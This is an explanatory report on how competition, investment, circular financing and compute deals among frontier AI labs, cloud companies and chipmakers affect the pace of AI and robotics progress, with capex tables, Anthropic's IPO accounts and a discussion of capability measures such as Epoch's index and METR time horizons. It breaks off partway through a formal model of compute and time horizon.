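# How competition, mergers and investment affect the pace of AI and robotics development

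## The companies, the money and how progress is measured

The pace of AI and robotics development is the rate at which systems gain new abilities. It depends on ideas and on physical resources, mostly chips, data centres and electricity, and at the leading edge a fairly small number of companies pay for most of both. These companies compete with each other, buy smaller firms, hire away each other's researchers and raise money from investors who expect them to win. Governments subsidise some of them and restrict others. It is hard to establish whether all this makes development faster, because nobody can observe what would have happened with less money, fewer rivals or common rules that limit every competitor equally.

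### Who supplies what to whom

A frontier lab is a company or division that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These labs train their models on specialised chips in very large data centres. Labs that do not own enough computing capacity rent it, mainly from hyperscalers, the companies that own and rent out data centres on the largest scale.

| Actor | Examples | Supplies | Needs |
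|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | AI models | Chips, researchers, money |
| Hyperscalers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Rented computing power | Chips, electricity, tenants |
| Chipmakers | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | Processors | Manufacturing capacity, large orders |
| Robot makers | Tesla, Unitree | Machines that act in the physical world | Motors, sensors, chips, control software |
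| Investors | Venture funds, shareholders, lenders | Money | Returns |
| States | United States, China | Subsidies, contracts, rules | Security, economic growth |

Many companies fill several of these roles. Google designs chips, owns data centres, trains the Gemini models and holds a stake in Anthropic, the lab that makes Claude. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its suppliers, competitors, investors and customers all at once, and warned that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Chipmakers also lend to their customers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Broadcom finances Anthropic's chip rent and lets the interest accumulate instead of collecting it in cash.

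Anthropic also rents computing capacity from a direct competitor. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed his AI lab xAI, including its Grok models and the Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the companies' filings and found that by October they had enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month from December, and up to $120.5 billion in total. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was the unnamed customer behind 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*. Google also rents from SpaceX, for about $920 million a month.

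In a prospectus passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, SpaceX described training its own Grok 5 model at Colossus II while renting out other computing capacity. But by late November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that Anthropic and Google brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue and that Musk was sidelining some internal projects, including Grok Imagine. So one lab's spending can finance a competitor while taking away chips the competitor might have used.

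### Capital expenditure, compute and algorithmic progress

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly chips, servers, buildings and power equipment. Compute means the computing work used to develop or run AI, and also the chips that supply it. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. When SpaceX buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, the purchase is capex for SpaceX and the rent is an operating cost for Anthropic, so adding the two figures counts the same chips twice.

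Not all AI capex pays for better models. Labs divide their compute between research experiments, the final training runs of models they release, and inference (running finished models for users). Much of the world's AI compute is also used outside frontier labs. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the operational total at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. It says the rest probably went to smaller developers, to systems that recommend posts and advertisements, and to models for images, biology and other fields. For some years, a lab can therefore increase its compute faster than total investment grows by taking a larger share of existing capacity.

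Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same compute produce a more capable model. If a new training method reaches an old test score with half the compute, it is worth as much to the lab for that purpose as doubling its chips. Company accounts do not list this progress separately. Its cost is spread over salaries and experimental compute, including failed experiments, and competitors who learn of the method can use it without paying that cost.

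### Three things called competition

Companies compete for customers through price, quality and reliability. They earn more with each sale, and a firm with the second-best model may still earn a good deal. A company may also want to be the first to reach a particular capability, such as a system that can do most of its maker's research. If only the first company gets the reward, the contest is a research race, and a strong second place may be worth little. States compete for military and economic advantage, and a government can keep an unprofitable national developer going.

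These rivalries overlap, but the gap between competitors differs from one to another. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Yet the Chinese firm Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), performs about as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. Anyone who argues that competition speeds up AI needs to specify which rivalry they mean, because a policy that weakens one may not affect the others.

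### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers usually test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. Epoch AI points out that most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score near the maximum and further improvement no longer shows. A single benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the long-run pace of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale.

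Few models have taken every test, so the method relies on overlaps. Suppose that the same group of models scores 90% on one benchmark and 20% on another. The second is evidently harder, and Epoch AI can then place a newer model that took only the harder test on the same scale as the older ones. In practice a statistical procedure estimates all the values together. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped, or logistic, curve:

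expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores one half. A steeper curve separates models more sharply, but over a narrower range of capability.

Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so it makes no sense to call a model at 150 "15% better" than one at 130. In principle, a ten-point gain is the same advance anywhere on the scale. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so one point is a little under a month of progress.

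The index has the same weaknesses as the tests it combines. Developers can tune their models to well-known tests, and there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively, which would make them look closer to the leaders than they are. A specialised model may score low despite being very good in its own field. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody retests it. A high score also does not guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own staff, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the Anthropic and OpenAI models that top the index. Because models take these tests on a computer, improvements in a robot's grip or balance would not necessarily affect the index.

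### The time horizon

The other common measure rates the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

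GPT-5's horizon, for instance, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but the model did not have an even chance of success on every task of about that length. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also does not measure how long a model can run unattended, since models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

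One doubling means the model reaches the same success rate on tasks that take a person twice as long. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, about five points corresponded to one doubling. If that still roughly held, 14 points a year would be nearly three doublings.

Doublings of the time horizon can represent different amounts of progress, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. As models moved through that 2-to-30-minute range, growth in their time horizon would have exaggerated the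 growth in their ability.

The estimates are also imprecise, and become more so as models outgrow the tasks. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The long-run slope is more reliable than any single estimate because the data span several orders of magnitude. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on early ones. It treats figures above 16 hours as unreliable on that set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

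Most of METR's tasks are tidy pieces of software work whose results a program can check. Horizons for mathematics are fairly similar, but those for tasks that require a model to see and operate a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. The January note put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Neither the time horizon nor the ECI is much use for judging the pace of robotics, because that requires tests on physical machines.

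### Why joint growth does not show the cause

Investment, competition and capability have risen together. Investment may have improved models by paying for more compute, but a new method may also have improved them and so persuaded investors to pay for more chips. Spending and capability would rise together in either case, so the correlation doesn't establish which caused the other.

For example, the ECI's leading edge has advanced faster since 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI puts the trend for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year, compared with 14 for the overall frontier since reasoning models appeared. The new method presumably explains some of the increase. The compute that companies put behind it and the other labs' rush to match the first may also have contributed. The index measures only the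 combined result, so it can't show how much each factor contributed.

Success also attracts money, so investment can be a result of progress as well as a cause. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes Anthropic rushing to secure computing capacity because of unexpected demand for its Claude Code and Cowork products. Epoch AI reports that the company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In this case, capability came first and much of the spending followed. Contracts can also make funding depend on success, and Rijo reported that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Crediting all the later progress to the later spending would therefore overstate the effect of investment.

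A slowdown at one company may also not slow the whole industry. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that, if Anthropic left, the chips it uses "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or go to SpaceX's own models, according to Cape Fear Advisors. While chips are scarce, a lab that spends less may slow itself down but speed up whichever company gets the chips instead. The overall pace could change much less than that lab's, and could rise or fall depending on whether the new user makes better or worse use of the chips.

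Economists can use formal models to study what might have happened under different conditions. They specify what each competitor gains from finishing first, finishing second or being careful, and work out how the competitors would behave. They then remove a rival or add a rule that applies to everyone, and see how the behavior changes. This makes the reasoning explicit, but the results are only as good as the assumptions about what each competitor gains.

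Experiments can establish cause more directly, for small questions. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the other group reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Random assignment guards against the possibility that better researchers chose the better model. Still, this was a pilot on a single task, and it measured how a better model affects research, not the effect of more money or another rival. The same method can't be used to study competition across an industry, because researchers can't assign rivals at random.

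Older industries are the nearest substitute for long-run evidence on how competition and mergers affect AI development. Drug companies and chipmakers have merged, split and competed for decades, leaving records of patents, products and abandoned projects. It is debatable how well their experience applies to AI, since AI methods can spread within months and all the leading developers depend on the same few chip suppliers.

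Sudden changes in spending or market structure can also help when their causes have little to do with how well the research is going, as with an export ban or a court's decision to block a merger. The SpaceX deal only partly fits this description. It gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts of new capacity in a short time, but Anthropic sought that capacity because Claude was selling well, and whatever made Claude sell might also explain any faster progress afterwards. If SpaceX ended the contract in 2027 because it wanted the chips for Grok, the effect on Anthropic's next models would be better evidence of what compute contributes.

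## How much is being invested, and where the money comes from

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta are among the largest buyers of AI chips and data centres. In the third quarter of 2026 these four companies spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. In all of 2023 they spent about $150 billion.

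### Capital expenditure since 2023

The table gives capital expenditure in billions of dollars, rounded.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Company forecasts for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 48 | 78 | 128 | 79 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 51 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | about 45 | 170 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 35 | 135–145 |
| Total | about 150 | about 245 | about 410 | over 210 | 720–740 |

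The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from the companies' financial reports, and those for 2026 come from Fitzgerald's compilation. Microsoft's third-quarter figure is the total minus the other three companies' figures. Its financial year ends in June, so the table regroups its quarters into calendar years. Definitions also differ slightly. Amazon's annual figures are cash purchases minus proceeds from sales and incentives, while its third-quarter figure includes finance leases, which are rentals that accountants treat as purchases.

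Some of this money has little to do with AI models. Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). About $51 billion of its third-quarter spending went to Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. Alphabet told investors that the vast majority of its spending went on technical infrastructure to support AI. About 65% of this went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the other 35% on data centres, which last seven to 40 years.

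The companies raised their combined spending forecasts from a little over $640 billion in January 2026 to between $720 billion and $745 billion by July. Microsoft has since cut its forecast by $5 billion, which it blamed on late deliveries of capacity from other firms, not weak demand. Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending will probably reach a trillion dollars that year.

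The market research firm TrendForce counts these four companies plus Oracle and the Chinese firms ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In October 2026 it forecast that the nine companies' combined capital expenditure would rise 106% to $957 billion in 2026, and by another 60%, to more than $1.5 trillion, in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce had earlier expected growth of 50% in 2027. Its total includes the four American companies, so it should not be added to the total in the table.

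These figures are in dollars, so part of the increase reflects higher component prices. Memory chip prices, for example, rose steeply from late 2025. If the average server cost 20% more in 2026 than a comparable one did in 2025, the 106% rise in TrendForce's total would buy only about 72% more servers. The 20% is an illustration, as the spending totals don't show the actual price increase.

Totals for private AI funding, such as those the database company Crunchbase publishes each quarter, measure the money that private companies raise from investors, such as the $65 billion Anthropic raised in May 2026. Adding these totals to capital expenditure can count the same money twice. If Anthropic spends $1 billion of that round renting chips from Amazon, and Amazon spends that $1 billion on more chips, it appears in both figures. Private funding also excludes shares that a company sells on a stock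 exchange, so the total can fall when a big lab goes public, even if investors are giving that lab more money than before.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

Anthropic made its accounts public on October 26, 2026, when it filed an S-1, the form a company uses to register shares with the US securities regulator before first selling them to the public. Its revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). A November 2 amendment added results for the third quarter of 2026. The figures below come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

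| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations by employees and others. It said that short-notice compute costs significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts.

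The company's net losses are far larger, at $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 and $23.3 billion for the third quarter, but most of that comes from accounting rules rather than spending. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. When the company's value rises, the notes are worth more, and Anthropic must record the increase as a loss. These revaluations made up about $72.4 billion of the first-half loss (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*).

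Compute is the largest real cost. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. That was more than half of its operating expenses and nearly three times what it spent on staff. Its operations still brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, partly because of the timing of customer payments and bills. By Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

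Anthropic's initial public offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the most ever raised in an IPO, and trading began on November 19, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company had planned on $70 to $78 a share. The final price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Anthropic may not have received all of the proceeds, because existing shareholders were also due to sell shares and the company receives nothing from their sales, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

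Anthropic has committed to spend far more on compute than it has spent so far. Its purchase commitments and leases total $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about $447.5 billion is due through 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, it would take in $67.8 billion over that year. That would not quite cover these commitments, and Anthropic also has to pay its employees. It could draw on its cash for a while, but the commitments average more than $100 billion a year through 2030.

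Anthropic may end up paying less or more than $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion of that is for arrangements that Anthropic or its supplier has a right to terminate, or that start only if certain conditions are met. Anthropic expects compute deals without fixed dollar amounts to cost another $150 billion to $175 billion. Some of its contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning it owes the money even if it doesn't use the capacity.

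OpenAI has disclosed much less. In June 2026 it announced that it had submitted an S-1 confidentially, and said of a listing that "it may be a while", as quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). A confidential submission lets regulators examine a company's accounts before investors can, so the public got no figures to compare with Anthropic's compute bill or commitments. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put OpenAI's last valuation at $730 billion and Anthropic's at $900 billion, excluding the money from Anthropic's May round. Valuations depend on what investors expect, so they are a poor guide to how much either lab spends. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic did badly relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, even though its revenue rose by nearly half.

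### Operating cash, debt and share sales

The large technology companies have paid for most of their AI spending with cash from their other businesses, but that is becoming harder. In the year to September 2026, Amazon's operations produced $168.3 billion in cash, and its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) was minus $42.4 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Amazon therefore spent about $211 billion on property and equipment. Its operations covered about 80% of that, and the rest had to come from its reserves or from outside.

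Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, partly because it paid a European Commission fine and a bill for chip inventory, according to Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026). Meta's was minus $2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). The four companies' combined free cash flow over twelve months was still positive at about $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

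So these companies are also turning to investors. In June 2026 Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). SpaceX raised $75 billion in its public offering the same month. Meta plans to create a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, which it can use to pay for investment, takeovers and staff without weakening its existing voting shareholders' control.

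Companies also arrange debt so that somebody else owns the chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were selling to lenders in the spring of 2026. Under the deal, lenders put money into a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for the deal. The vehicle buys Google's AI chips (TPUs) and leases them to Anthropic, and the rent repays the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, supports the value of the safer notes. According to Forkast, those notes therefore carry Broadcom's credit rating instead of Anthropic's. This makes lenders more willing to buy them, but Broadcom could lose money if Anthropic can't pay and nobody else wants the chips.

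Arrangements like this can keep AI infrastructure out of the capital expenditure of the company that uses it. Meta owns only 20% of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent them from 2028 and 2029. Outside investors bear the remaining $33 billion or so. For this reason, the totals in the table could understate what the four companies are having built.

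### How Amazon's money returns to Amazon

Chipmakers and cloud companies also invest in the labs that buy from them. AMD, for example, has committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic in connection with a deal to supply the lab with two gigawatts of AMD chips, according to Forkast. Critics call such deals circular, because some of the investment comes back to the investor as sales. Amazon's relationship with Anthropic is a well-documented case.

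1. Amazon invests in Anthropic. It bought $8.0 billion of convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and contributed $5 billion to the round of May 2026, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026).
2. Anthropic commits to Amazon. It agreed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years, for up to five gigawatts of capacity, as InterCapital lists.
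3. Amazon builds. It buys chips and data centres to supply this capacity, which adds to its capital expenditure. As it meets delivery milestones, Anthropic gains access to more of Amazon's money through a credit facility. In July 2026 that facility had $15.0 billion left, and Amazon also had an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more.
4. Anthropic pays its AWS bills. Amazon records these payments as cloud revenue.
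5. Other investors buy into Anthropic at a higher price. Amazon then marks up its own stake. In the first quarter of 2026 it booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains this way, and Fortune (2026) attributes $12.3 billion of that to a revaluation after one of Anthropic's funding rounds.

The gains in the last step are on paper, so Amazon can't pay for chips with them unless it sells shares or borrows against them, but they affect its reported profit. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon booked $9.5 billion of gains on Anthropic. A year later, its operating income had risen from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion, but its net income had fallen slightly, mostly because it had no comparable gain that quarter.

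Amazon's money could cover at most a third of the $100 billion Anthropic has committed to spend at AWS. The notes, the May investment, the remaining credit facility and the option total at most $33 billion, so Anthropic has to find at least the other two thirds from customers or other investors. It also buys compute from other suppliers, so it doesn't have to spend Amazon's investment at AWS. The charge that Amazon is simply buying its own revenue is therefore too strong for this deal.

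The arrangement concentrates risk. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, Amazon could, at about the same time, lose a large customer, lose part of the value of its stake, and be left with chips it had installed for Anthropic. An investor who treats AWS revenue and the Anthropic stake as two separate reasons to buy Amazon shares is partly counting the same thing twice.

### The debate over a bubble

People who think the boom is fragile first point out that the labs have made longer commitments than their customers have. Usage-based sales, which can stop at short notice, provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, while its compute contracts run for years. Anthropic also warned that failing to meet some obligations could put it in default on others, Franzen reports. A modest fall in demand could then quickly lead to defaults on several contracts.

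The cloud companies also depend on a few customers for much of their future business. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for compute, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. An amendment to the filing a week later raised Google's part from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. In October, AWS reported a backlog (signed orders it has yet to fulfil) of $578 billion, according to 鲍 (2026) in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese account of Amazon's earnings call. If that backlog includes all of Anthropic's commitment to AWS, Anthropic accounts for at least a sixth of it.

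The suppliers have obligations of their own. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, along with $152 billion of leases that had not yet started and other obligations. These sums also cover inventory and energy and are spread over many years, but they limit how quickly Alphabet could cut back if customers did not appear.

Rising cloud sales are one piece of evidence that demand supports the spending. AWS revenue rose 39.3% to $46.0 billion in the third quarter, its fastest growth in nearly five years, and its operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $31 billion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers took up the capacity almost as fast as it was installed.

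Cloud sales are not fully independent evidence, because AI labs are among the customers and pay partly with investors' money. Revenue from the labs' own customers is stronger evidence. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September, and about 250 of them brought in more than $10 million. Some of these customers may be start-ups that also depend on investment, but this seems unlikely to explain most of $17 billion of revenue in a quarter.

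Anthropic's third-quarter loss is also evidence of demand for compute, because the company paid a large premium to get capacity at short notice. If the industry had already built too much, suppliers would have competed to rent out idle chips, and short-notice capacity should have been cheap.

But customers may be paying less for each unit of work. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. The lower prices may reflect competition among labs, falling costs or both. A lab whose prices fall has to sell more to pay a fixed compute bill.

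These two cases concern different years, and both could be right. The evidence of demand is good for the chips now running but much weaker for the capacity due between 2028 and 2045, because nobody has yet promised to pay for most of what the labs will do with that capacity. Share prices were also mixed. Anthropic's shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price while US share indexes fell to seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

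The effect of a collapse on the pace of AI development would depend partly on when it came. Existing chips and data centres would keep working after a fall in share prices, and bankrupt owners might rent them out cheaply. Take-or-pay contracts would keep some payments coming for a time. New orders would fall first, and computing capacity would grow more slowly a year or more later. Labs that rely on outside money would presumably have to cut research sooner than Alphabet or Microsoft, which could keep funding it from their other businesses.

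### Why each company keeps spending

The companies often justify their spending by the danger of falling behind. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai told analysts that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. In 鲍's account of Amazon's October 2026 call, Jassy similarly said that the company must invest to keep its leading position and that AI was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. He also assured investors that "we can fund this plan."

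To illustrate this reasoning with invented numbers, suppose a company must order data centres before it knows whether demand will be strong. If it builds and demand is weak, it loses $10 billion on idle equipment. If it doesn't build and demand is strong, its customers sign long contracts with a rival, and it loses $30 billion of future profit. Building has the smaller expected loss whenever the chance of strong demand is above 25%, so a company could decide to build even if it thought weak demand was more likely.

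The company could lose $30 billion by building late because customers could go to rivals. If no rival had capacity, most customers would have to wait, and the company might lose only $10 billion. It would then build only if it thought strong demand was more likely than not. When several companies compete, each may order capacity to serve the same customers, so together they can build more than any of them expects the market to need.

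Earnings calls are weak evidence that executives think this way, because executives use them partly to reassure shareholders about spending that has already begun. Companies also have reasons to invest besides competition. Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and a company that expected such growth would build data centres even if it had no rivals. The rivalry he described is mostly over cloud customers, not over who builds the best model. He expects six to eight frontier models of similar quality within two or three years, and Amazon can sell computing power to the makers of many of them.

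Unlike any single competitor, shareholders could restrain all these companies at once, and they have shown some unease. Alphabet's shares fell sharply after its third-quarter results, and Amazon's fell 7% in after-hours trading after its own. Amazon still kept its plan to spend $220 billion in 2026.

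## How spending turns into more capable models

Amazon's planned $220 billion in spending can't improve AI models until it has paid for working chips, and only the chips that labs use for research and training make models more capable directly. New investment can take years to put chips to those uses, and a good part of it is spent on other things.

### From a dollar to a model

When a cloud company spends money on AI, some of it pays for land, buildings and power equipment, and more of it pays for servers and the network that connects them. A gigawatt-scale data centre, which uses roughly as much electricity as a million American homes, takes about 2.1 years to build, by Epoch AI's estimate. A lab then rents the finished capacity with money from customers or investors.

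Part of this capacity serves customers, which helps pay for the next model but doesn't make the existing one more capable. Serving and research are also becoming harder to separate, because the labs' own researchers now rely on coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

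Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 was almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. These totals include computing used to serve customers as well as for research, so they don't measure how quickly research budgets are growing.

### How much of the growth in compute comes from money

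The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Labs achieved this by using more chips at once and training for longer, which both cost more money, and by switching to better chips, which provide more computing for the same money. Epoch AI's growth rates make it possible to estimate roughly how much of the increase came from higher spending and how much from better chips.

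| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× | Since 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | No start date given |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | Since 2023 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |

If a lab spends 3.5 times as much and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing, its compute grows by a factor of 3.5 × 1.49, or about 5.2, which is close to the fivefold growth Epoch AI observed. Because the two factors multiply, logarithms give each one's share of the growth. The natural logarithm of 3.5 is 1.25 and that of 1.49 is 0.40, so higher spending accounts for 1.25 out of 1.65, or roughly three quarters.

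The split is approximate, since the rates cover different periods. Performance per dollar also improves in spurts: it was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In a flat year, nearly all the growth in compute would have to come from spending. Chipmakers pay for better designs partly with profits from earlier sales, so chips would probably have improved more slowly with less AI investment. The three-quarters estimate may therefore understate the contribution of spending.

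### Experiments and final training runs

Less than half of the compute a lab uses for research and development goes into the models it releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese labs that disclosed their research spending before listing in Hong Kong.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
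|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, models the companies never released, and other research. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of MiniMax's and Z.ai's final training runs from the number of calculations, the speed of the chips and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They had to guess what share of the chips' peak speed the training achieved and, for some models, the number of calculations.

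MiniMax's share is particularly uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training cost. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, close to the other two, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo. The shares also measure spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments while researchers fix bugs or wait for the next trial.

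A lab that had to cut its research compute by 10% could therefore keep its next final training run at full size and give up some experiments. Its next model might hardly suffer, but later models would, because the lab would have fewer tested ideas to put into them. This delayed effect would be easy to overlook in a short-run comparison of spending and model quality.

### A model of compute and the time horizon

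*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a formal model relating a lab's compute to the 50% time horizon of its AI models.

Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute for training and E the compute for experiments. A stands for the efficiency of the lab's algorithms, so that doubling A is worth as much as doubling the training compute. The first equation makes the time horizon depend on the two together:

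Y = F(A × C)

The second describes how quickly algorithms improve:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

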